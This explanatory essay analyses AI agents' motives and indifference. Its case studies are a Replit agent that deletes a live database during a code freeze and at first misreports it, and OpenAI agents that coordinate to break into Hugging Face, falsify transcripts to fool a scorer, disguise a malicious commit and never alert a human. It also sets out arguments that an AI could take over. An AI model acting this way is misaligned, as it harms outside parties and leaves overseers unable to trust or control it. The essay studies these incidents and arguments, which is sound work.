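# Motives and indifference in AI agents

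## What a motive is, and what an explanation without one looks like

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that completes a task by taking many actions in a row with tools. Agents write and run software, search the web and deal with customers. Some have also given their users false accounts of what they did, destroyed data or attacked outside computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. People disagree about how to explain such conduct. Some hold that advanced AI pursues its goals and is indifferent to people. Others deny that it has motives and see only a process running. Some ascribe motives because doing so predicts the behaviour best, and others think that a model acts out the human characters it learned from text. The explanation people choose affects what engineers try to repair after an incident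 and who gets blamed.

### How developers build and run an agent

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turns incoming text into a prediction of the text that follows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Much of the text is by people and about people. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study from the AI company Anthropic (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), points out that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a network that predicts such text well probably represents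 emotional states in some form.

Post-training then prepares the model for use. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that received a high score. The score may depend on which answers people prefer or, in mathematics and coding, on whether the answer is correct. Developers also train the model to respond as one character, typically a helpful assistant. They cannot specify what that character should do in every situation, and Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the model fills the gaps using what it learned about people during pre-training. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before and between their actions.

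A model alone only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent with scaffolding, ordinary software wrapped around the model. The scaffolding combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any recent results into one input. It passes this to the model, runs any command in the reply, and adds the result to the next input. The loop repeats until the task ends or the budget runs out. Since the model's weights are a file, a developer can run many copies at once. The copies share whatever they learned in training, but each works from its own text, so two copies can act on quite different information unless they can exchange messages.

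### Goals, intentions, motives, emotions and feelings

"It was trying to", "it meant to", "it wanted to" and "it was angry" sound similar, and swapping them usually does little harm when we talk about people, but the differences start to matter when we talk about machines.

A goal is the least demanding of these notions. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) describes rational analysis, a method from psychology in which an observer assigns a system a goal and works out what behaviour would best achieve it in a given environment. By this method, an observer can say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room within a temperature range without saying that it desires this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action likewise places a spider's purposeful movements on a lower level than intentional action.

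An intention is more than a strongest desire because it adds a commitment to doing some particular thing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) notes, someone who has decided to act is in a sense already embarked on acting. A motive is the reason for doing that thing, and the same intention can have very different motives. In the English murder case *Inglis*, which Güver (2024) discusses in *The Unity of Motive*, a mother distraught at her son's coma after a head injury injected him with a lethal dose of heroin. She intended to kill him, and the court convicted her of murder, but her motive was to end what she took to be his suffering. If she had instead killed him intentionally because she disliked him and wanted to be rid of him, in the court's view she would have been no more or less guilty. People also do things on purpose for no particular reason, such as doodling,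 so an intention can exist without a further motive.

Writers disagree about what a motive is. Some legal writers treat it as a cause behind the intention, such as jealousy or greed. Others treat it as a further intention, such as a burglar's intention to steal after entering a building. Güver argues that both are desires, and that a desire is a disposition to behave in ways that aim at some outcome. Greed, for instance, is a desire to amass possessions. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe denies that motives are causes. She points to backward-looking motives, such as revenge, and to motives that put an act in a certain light, as in "he did it out of friendship". Güver's account is easier to use in work on AI agents, because experimenters can test for a disposition by changing an agent's situation and observing what it does. Below, "motive" means a state that favours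 some outcome and explains why the agent acted as it did.

Emotions sometimes supply motives, but not always. Güver takes up Anscombe's example of someone who shrieks because a face in the window startles her. Being startled explains the shriek but is not a motive for it, because the shriek serves no end. People can also have a motive without emotion, as when a burglar steals calmly.

Whether an agent consciously feels anything is a separate question. Sofroniew and colleagues found representations of emotion concepts inside Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that alter what the model does. They call the resulting patterns functional emotions and stress that these do not imply any subjective experience. One can therefore think that an agent acted out of something like desperation without deciding whether it felt anything.

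### Dennett's three stances

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about beliefs and desires in machines without first settling what beliefs and desires are. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer.

Someone predicting a chess computer's move from the physical stance would trace the energy of the input through the circuits until the machine printed a move. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice, although the physical stance is what one needs to predict that an unplugged computer will do nothing. From the design stance, one follows the program and assumes that every part works as designed. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict this way. A human opponent instead adopts what Dennett called the intentional stance. The opponent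 supposes that the machine has certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and certain information about the board, and asks what the most rational move would be. This seldom yields a single answer, but it cuts a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

One person can use all three stances without contradiction: the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when rewriting its program, and the physical stance when repairing its hardware. We judge a stance by how well it predicts, and Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, uses a lectern to show that a stance can fail this test. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. With a chess engine, the intentional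 stance gives predictions that no other practical method supplies. Anyone can adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is a matter of objective fact.

Dennett wrote in 1971 that lingering doubts about whether the engine really has beliefs and desires are misplaced, because the calculation comes out the same whether one speaks of the computer's beliefs or its "information-store". Datteri reads the theory this way, as treating beliefs and desires as useful fictions. Ten years later Dennett made the stronger claim that any system for which the strategy yields many reliable predictions is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He called his position a milder sort of realism and based it on an argument that the patterns of belief and desire in behaviour are real. He did not claim that beliefs sit in the head like stored sentences, or that a system the strategy predicts well must be conscious.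 He also allowed that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they hold.

The intentional stance assumes rationality, so we cannot use it to predict blunders. This weakness matters a good deal for agents. Dennett observed that when a prediction fails, we first revise our view of what the other party knew or wanted, and only later doubt that they were rational. A patient observer can therefore defend almost any motive by attributing another belief to the agent.

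### Explanations that mention no motive

A process explanation accounts for behaviour without reference to what the agent wants. Some process explanations are based on mechanism, meaning what the network computes, such as which internal representations were active when the model wrote a command and what happens to the command if researchers strengthen or suppress them. Others are based on training history. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model began to flatter its users, and the company suggested that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the flattery. Others are based on circumstances, meaning what the task and environment allowed. One agent with remote access to a user's computer altered the system until the computer no longer worked, and tighter limits on that access could have prevented the damage whatever was going on inside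 the model.

Both incidents appear in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which adapts methods that aviation and other safety-critical fields use to investigate accidents. The paper sorts causes into system factors (training, standing instructions, scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the available information) and cognitive errors, with the aim of finding a repair for each. If an agent reads a web page with malicious instructions planted in it and sends a user's private data to a stranger, for example, the developer can screen incoming text more strictly, block the agent from such pages, or both. The cognitive errors include misunderstanding a request and deciding badly. These terms partly describe the agent as if it had a mind, so the distinction between process and motive is less clear than either side of the dispute tends to assume.

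A good process explanation does not by itself rule out a motive. When a greedy person steals from an unlocked till, we can explain the theft by how their brain works, the past that encouraged their greed, and the unlocked till, without concluding that greed had nothing to do with it. Those who say that agents have no motives need a further premise, for instance that once we know the mechanism, the training and the circumstances, attributing a motive does not improve our predictions. Process explanations are still more useful to engineers, who cannot work out from "it wanted to" what to change in the training data or the permissions.

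### What "indifferent" can mean

The word "indifferent" causes trouble of its own, because writers use it for three different things.

Indifference can describe an agent that has goals but gives no weight to people's interests. Such an agent doesn't wish anyone harm. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on intention comes close. A man whose job is to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He doesn't intend or want the harm, but he poisons the household intentionally, since he knows what the pumping does. He may care about the people a little and about his wages more, which would make him callous but not strictly indifferent.

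"Indifferent" can also describe a process that has no goals. Floodwater is indifferent to the people whose houses it enters only because it isn't trying to do anything. Unlike an agent with goals, which will look for a way around an obstacle, water just flows where the slope takes it.

Or the word can describe behaviour that stays the same whether or not people would be harmed. This use leaves the cause of the behaviour open. An agent might act this way because it gives people no weight, because it did not notice the danger, or because it took the whole situation for a simulation. Nor does a change in behaviour prove concern for people, since training may have penalised whatever looked harmful.

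### One deletion in each vocabulary

In July 2025, the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software, the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to PC Gamer, the agent first told Lemkin that the database "now appears empty" and that something must have happened since the last login. When Lemkin asked directly, it said it had deleted everything without permission. It also said it had panicked when its queries came back empty.

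"Panicked" describes an emotion. If the word fits at all, it fits in the way "startled" fits the woman at the window, by naming a trigger for the deletion and not its purpose. The agent also chose the word afterwards, in reply to a question, and people often explain their mistakes that way. No one can tell from a chat log whether the agent felt panic.

The agent's goal, as far as anyone assigned it one, was working software. Its intention is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes the consideration that moves someone to act from the fact that explains the act. Othello is moved to kill Desdemona by her supposed infidelity, but the fact that explains the killing is that he believes she was unfaithful. If the agent took the empty results to mean that the database held nothing, it intended to run a command but did not intend to destroy anyone's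 records. Its motive may have been a preference for a clean restart or for hiding an earlier mistake, and the deletion is consistent with either.

Taking the physical stance would mean tracing charges through chips, which is useful here only if some hardware failed. From the design stance, we would have wrongly predicted that a coding tool would respect a freeze. The intentional stance works a little better, because we could foresee that an agent with the goal of working software and the belief that the database was broken might wipe it and start again. But Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval, so we also have to assume either that it gave this instruction little weight or that it had lost track of it, which are very different assumptions.

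A process explanation based on mechanism would identify the computation that led from the empty results to the delete command. One based on training history might be that the agent's practice tasks rewarded a working program and never penalised lost data. That is a guess, but Replit could check it. The circumstances are easier to establish. The agent could alter live data, and the freeze did not change that.

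"It was indifferent to the people in the database" could mean that the agent pursued its task and gave them no weight, that it had no goal and an input led to a command, or that it would have deleted the records no matter who stood to lose. One can test the last reading without deciding whether the agent has goals, by giving it the same task many times, working from backups, with real records in half the runs and dummy data in the rest.

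## What OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face break-in, and the reasons they wrote down

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while the company was testing their hacking ability. Lemkin's trouble with the Replit agent left little more than a chat log, but this break-in left the transcripts of more than a thousand agents, including their chains of thought. We can therefore compare what the agents did with what they wrote while doing it.

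OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published their own analysis the same day. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the METR and Redwood analysis is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fuller source on the agents' reasoning.

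### The hacking test

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to extract a "flag", a string of data that proves the attack worked. Each agent's instructions were to use only the specified weakness, with a warning that it would fail if it got the flag any other way. From 7 July OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough budget to work for days. Each ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate, but they all installed software through the same internal service.

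METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. In its technical report, OpenAI says it trained the research model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other capabilities. The training also encouraged unwanted habits. When OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and that some had earned high scores by doing so. More of them had also shared data with other agents through improvised channels.

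OpenAI wanted to measure the most that its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that its products use to block dangerous hacking. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that customers' agents get, and no second model reviewed their riskier actions. OpenAI's system for monitoring chains of thought didn't cover the test either. The company later found that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

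These conditions made a large difference. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new evaluation of how readily a model attacks outside systems during ExploitGym. The rate of such attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and scaffolding. Any explanation of the break-in, whether or not it appeals to motives, has to be consistent with an effect of that size.

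Many of the tasks were also impossible, though sources differ on how many. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness, which would be roughly 270 to 360 of the 898 tasks. They included these tasks unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell whether a weakness can be exploited. OpenAI instead counted the tasks that none of its models had ever answered correctly before the incident, and found 198 (22%). Some of these may just be very hard. The count would also leave out any impossible task for which a model had once found the right flag by a forbidden route, which may partly explain why it is lower than the developers' estimate. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

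### From a request for help to a break-in

Agents had been leaving one another notes in the shared software service since May, during training. By 4 July their traffic had grown so heavy that the service went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, accidentally erasing the notes, and resumed testing. One internal team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people leading the outage response did not understand what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signals the company missed or failed to act on.

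Late on 8 July an agent started a new message board. It had concluded that its task was impossible, because the target program threw away the output of the bug it was supposed to exploit. It had also noticed other agents using the software service, and it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

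Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Submitting a calculated flag would have earned full marks. But some agents had got onto the internet and read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the days of work that followed could not have improved any agent's score.

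The agents did that work to fool a check that did not exist. Some tried to replace their target program with an easier one, and others tried to alter their transcripts or tamper with the grading. When the agent that had started the board was running low on budget, an agent that METR calls PHASEONE[big] inherited its notes and sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents that had already seen their calculated flag described themselves as "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find the flag in their transcripts and disqualify them.

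The agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could contain clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent came across valid Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them with the others. Early the next day it found a way to read files on one of the company's servers. By that afternoon another agent was running its own commands there, and hundreds of agents had dropped other projects to help. About 700 agents took part in the attack in all. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined it, although some may have joined only briefly.

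According to OpenAI's reconstruction, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, but others kept working on OpenAI's own systems. They had gained administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July, when an alert led OpenAI to investigate.

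### The reasons the agents gave

METR had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason in their chains of thought. Most agents had several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Getting at the scorer, its code or information about it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
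| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning a favour | 21 |

The same analysis classified the main reason as understanding the scorer for around 60 of the agents, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, so the large differences in the table are more reliable than the small ones.

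OpenAI's explanation has shifted. In its first statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". In August it still named looking up solutions online as a primary driver, but also reported that most of the agents already had the correct flag and kept going because of what they expected the scorer to check. METR's emphasis on the scorer fits that second observation better, since wanting the answer gives an agent no reason to continue once it has one, but wanting to pass does if the agent is wrong about how the scoring works. Agents were posting this mistaken belief to the board before the break-in began, so nobody had to invent it afterwards to make the behaviour look rational, as one would with Dennett's lectern.

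Many of the agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help. The agent that first ran commands on the company's servers hoped to find the logs of earlier agents and wrote that, even if those agents had all failed, the "logs could have novel exploration". It added that it had budget left and could "help broader ecosystem".

This kind of remark was common. Agents gave away discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR noticed hardly any explicit trading and no free-riding. Some agents set up scripts that would report on the scorer after their own run had ended, too late for them to use the information. One of them reasoned, "So diagnostics not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add". Yet helping peers came up for only 21 of the 100 agents in the table. This motive helps explain how the board worked in general more than why agents attacked Hugging Face.

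Some agents also put their own tasks at risk. The group wanted to learn whether a crashed target would come back in modified form, so it needed volunteers to crash theirs, with no way to recover them if the experiment failed. In a related experiment, one agent urged another to try forcing a reset of its own sandbox. The second agent agreed, and its transcript ends right afterwards. Agent KAM1196A promised to take down its target, writing "We should obey collective", and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that a poisoned agent had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A appears to have gone through with it.

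These sacrifices were more limited than they may seem. Many of the volunteers believed they were poisoned, so they thought they were giving up very little. One that still had a large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational". The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts deleted its own a few minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed what the group would learn.

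Other agents' messages could also override an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes one agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, noting that its instructions covered the target program and not an outside company. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead, although no human had authorised anything. Agents may have treated messages on the board as instructions because OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents in some settings. One researcher raised this possibility with METR, which did not investigate it.

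### What they knew and what they hid

The agents understood that Hugging Face was not part of the test. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". METR often found such remarks in a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, and found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. Some agents called the attack unethical. Another noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

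Fewer than a tenth of the 533 agents stayed out of the attack. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and took no part. OpenAI quotes agents that "walked away", one of which called the attack "clearly unethical" and added "We won't". Neither organisation counted the refusals, so we do not know how many agents stayed out on ethical grounds.

More often, an agent took part in the attack but ruled out a particular step. One decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, because of the ethical risk, but went on using stolen credentials. Another had found a way to send email and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and no email was sent. The vetoing agent's name, 38148C, matches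 that of the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials, except for the capital letter. These agents seem to have held back more from contacting a stranger under a pretext than from breaking into a company's servers.

No agent alerted a human. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only between three and six agents that considered doing so. One thought about reporting some exposed credentials but decided it was not its task. Another wrote "We can notify? No user", and did not look for another way to alert someone. Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead.

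The agents put a lot of effort into deception, nearly all of it aimed at software. At least 20% of those in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% falsified a transcript's record of what a command had done. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests. When agents explained why they wanted to alter a transcript, they always wrote about the automated scorer and never about human readers. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers. Agents often wrote about getting past OpenAI's and Hugging Face's automated security checks as well.

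One exception was an agent that submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as temporary network diagnostics, which would mislead any employee who read it. Another agent chose one stolen account over the rest because it looked more established, and so more likely to get a request approved. A falsified transcript would also deceive a person who relied on it, even if the agent had only the scorer in mind.

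### What the investigators could not check

The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the text and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, so many of the published excerpts are paraphrases. METR says that, apart from omissions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

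The agreed scope ran from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. So we depend on OpenAI's analysis of its own model for the training history.

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, and told METR that even its own researchers could not use it. METR could read what the agents had written, but it could not put the same model back in the same situation with a solvable task, or without a message board, to see whether it would still attack Hugging Face. Even taken at face value, the chains of thought show only which reasons accompanied the break-in, not which of them it depended on.

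Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. The investigators spot-checked the results where they could. One of the agents left out a large amount of data when making a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

The analysis agents also tended to take on the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The one that wrote up the malicious change to Hugging Face's repository did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the other agents on the board had approved it. METR warns that its anecdotes may therefore be too charitable about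 the agents' reasoning, or exaggerate how well they coordinated. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying about what it read, but was not confident that it would have noticed such lies.

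## The view that advanced AI is indifferent to people rather than hostile

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they were trying to pass a test and the company's servers looked useful. METR's list of their reasons does not include a wish to hurt the company or its employees. For almost two decades, some writers on AI risk had expected AI to pursue its goals with determination but without malice, although they mostly had far more powerful systems in mind.

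The best-known statement of the view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you." The danger is that it could put the matter in your body to some other use. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was writing about an AI that could rearrange matter throughout the solar system to suit its goal. The rearrangement would kill us unless the AI specifically took into account its effects on living things. Failing to build an AI that cares about those effects would be enough for this to happen, even if nobody built a malicious one.

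### The premises

Yudkowsky once listed his premises and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of them he denied. MIRI has published later versions. Combined, they run roughly like this:

1. AI can become far more capable than people.
2. An AI that capable will pursue goals.
3. Its intelligence won't by itself give it goals that suit us, and developers don't know how to make sure that it has them.
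4. Resources, and the absence of rivals, help with almost any goal.
5. People use resources, consist of resources, and might build a rival.

Therefore, once such an AI can take what we need to live, it will do so unless it gives our survival enough weight to refrain.

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, argue that AI progress is not limited to the human level. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match of the board game Go against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. They also think a superintelligent AI would very likely be goal-oriented. Companies already train for something like this, since an agent that gives up when its first plan fails is not very useful.

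In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a brilliant AI might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

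The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, but it doesn't depend on that view. Even if some moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, a highly intelligent AI might never form those beliefs, or might have a stronger conflicting desire. Caplan (2016) found much of Yudkowsky's wording too full of jargon to judge, but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point in Toronto in November 2026. Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that Hinton called the difference between being intelligent and "wanting what we want" the central difficulty.

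Bostrom's thesis allows for both a sand-counting AI and a kind one, but he notes that it does not tell us how easy either goal would be to give an AI. Much therefore depends on whether developers can reliably produce the goals they want. In 2012, Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build an AI that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. Nobody was then building AI agents from models trained on billions of pages of human writing, and people now disagree about how much this newer approach changes the odds.

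Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that AIs with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals. Most agents need to go on existing to achieve their goals, so they have a reason to preserve themselves even if they don't value survival for its own sake. They have similar reasons to stop anyone from changing their goals, to improve their reasoning and technology, and to acquire resources. We can therefore predict something about an AI's behaviour without knowing its final goals, although not the particular plan it will choose.

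In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) argues that an AI completely indifferent to people could still have reason to kill us, even with a whole universe to mine. Living things contain a lot of energy, and the AI could harvest both them and the sun, so it only matters whether the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. If the AI harvested only the sun, Earth would freeze and we would die anyway. People who have built one superintelligence could also build another, which might become a serious competitor, and getting rid of them could be easier than guarding against them indefinitely.

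Soares also doesn't expect us to survive as trading partners. We keep cows partly because we can't yet turn their parts into anything more useful than a cow. An AI that could rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner wouldn't have that reason to keep us. Horse numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and the remaining horses are there because some people like them. An AI that enjoyed having us around would keep us too, but Soares thinks we don't know how to make one and are not on course to find out.

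### How seeking resources can look like greed

People usually want more than they need to survive. Bostrom attributes much of this to comfort and above all to social life, where wealth brings status, friends and influence. One might infer that an AI with no rivals to impress would stop acquiring resources once it had enough computers to run on.

Bostrom thinks this inference is a mistake, because matter, energy and time are useful for almost anything. An AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but if the AI has nothing better to do and loses nothing by using resources, it never has a reason to stop. An AI that cares only about what happens in one small region of space could likewise use the rest of the universe to build defences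 around that region, or computers to work out how to arrange it better.

From outside, the paperclip AI's collecting of resources would look like greed. Güver describes greed as a desire to amass possessions, but the AI wants possessions only for what it can do with them. A miser holds on to money that would buy other things the miser wants, whereas the AI would give up everything it had for a slightly better chance that the paperclips were right. Bostrom also avoids calling this kind of instrumental goal a "drive", because the word suggests an urge that a person might struggle to resist. Most people file tax returns because not filing would interfere with much else that they want, and nobody says they have a drive to file them. Agents running simulated businesses have behaved in ways that look greedy, and some of them may also have been gathering resources only as a means to another goal.

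The prediction is strongest for a superintelligence with advanced technology and no rivals. Bostrom says that agents that can't easily gather and use resources may often find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort, and that competition complicates matters in ways we don't fully understand. Not every present-day agent should be expected to hoard computers, but some do seek resources on a smaller scale. Many of the agents in METR's sample joined the attack partly to obtain credentials or shared infrastructure, which are useful to an agent whatever its task.

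### Malice, indifference and care in numbers

Suppose that an agent is choosing between two plans. Plan A scores 100 on its task but does 10 units of harm to people, and plan B scores 99 and does none. The agent rates each plan by taking its score and subtracting the harm multiplied by a weight, w:

value = task score − w × harm

Plan A is then worth 100 − 10w, and plan B is worth 99. With w = 0, the agent picks A because it is worth one more point. With w above 0.1, the harm lowers A's value by more than one point, so the agent picks B. An agent with a negative w counts harm as a benefit, but it makes the same choice here as an agent with w = 0, which already picks A.

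If A scores only 98, an indifferent agent switches to B because B now scores higher. An agent with w below −0.1 still picks A, giving up a point to do harm. So a malicious agent will accept a lower score to harm people and a caring one will accept a lower score to avoid harming them, while an indifferent agent will do neither. The table adds a case in which both plans score 99.

| Weight on harm (w) | A scores 100, B 99 | Both score 99 | A scores 98, B 99 |
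|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (care) | B | B | B |
| 0.05 (slight care) | A | B | B |
| 0 (indifference) | A | either | B |
| −0.05 (slight malice) | A | A | B |
| −0.2 (malice) | A | A | A |

When the harmful plan scores higher, four of these five agents choose it, including one that cares about people slightly. A single harmful act that helped an agent with its task is therefore weak evidence about whether the agent is malicious. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face fall under this case, because they expected to learn something useful about how they would be scored. Choices between plans with equal scores are more informative, because even a tiny weight on people's welfare then decides the choice, but the test must be repeated often enough to rule out chance.

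A harmless choice can also mislead us about an agent's motives. An indifferent agent that would otherwise prefer a harmful plan may choose a harmless one because it expects a penalty if someone catches it doing harm. Once it believes that nobody is watching, it will prefer the harmful plan again. Bostrom warns that an AI that wants decimals of pi may promote human welfare for as long as this gets it more decimals, and then destroy us as soon as it expects to get more that way.

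According to the indifference view, an advanced AI has goals but neither hates people nor feels affection for them. People sometimes compare such an AI to a hurricane because both can do harm without hating anyone, but the comparison leaves out the AI's goals. If one plan is blocked, the AI will search for another that scores well, which a hurricane can't do. The indifference view is therefore incompatible with the claim that AI has no motives at all.

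Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, gave the lectures in Toronto at which Hinton spoke. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano defined an AI takeover as a situation in which "there are AI systems pursuing goals" and those systems make the decisions. He also told the audience that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident", according to Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. On the indifference view, "accident" is accurate in that neither the developers nor the AI would be trying to kill anyone. The AI would still have deliberately taken the actions that caused the deaths, like the man who keeps pumping poisoned water to earn his wages.

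### Whether a little kindness would be enough

Christiano replied to Soares in 2023. He thought an AI takeover was about as likely as not to kill billions of people. But he guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources available to it by killing us. Keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. Even a very slight preference for our survival would outweigh gains that small.

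In the formula, if killing everyone lets plan A score 100, sparing us lowers plan B's score by only a ten-millionth of a point, even at the top of Christiano's range. With the harm still at 10 units, the agent chooses B for any w above a hundred-millionth. Christiano pointed out that people spend more than that on all sorts of things. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and we would pay far more than this to preserve the environment, or even to treat fictional characters well. He expected an AI's preferences to be messy too, and knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make him confident an AI would not care about us at all.

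Keeping humans alive would take so few of an AI's resources that even a tiny preference for or against our survival could determine whether we live. Christiano included AIs that might "just not like humans very much" among the dangers, but he worried more about other causes of death. AIs at war with one another might need to grab resources fast, since a few days' lead could decide who wins, and a fairly weak AI might find threats and killing the easiest way to take over. He thought it possible that an AI would kill us for resources out of complete indifference, but less likely than any of these.

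Soares answered that the post was only meant to explain why an AI would kill us if it were utterly indifferent. He acknowledged, "for the third time, with some exasperation", that this does not show that an AI would be indifferent. He said he hadn't thought much about the details of that question, but he gave some reasons to doubt that a little kindness would help. He thought that making a highly capable AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it reflects and grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals. He also did not expect long wars over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

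Soares found it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but such an AI might build that instead of keeping us. He compared this to people who preserve a wilderness but change it to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own taste. An AI that treated us this way might produce an improved copy of humanity, and Soares would count that as our death.

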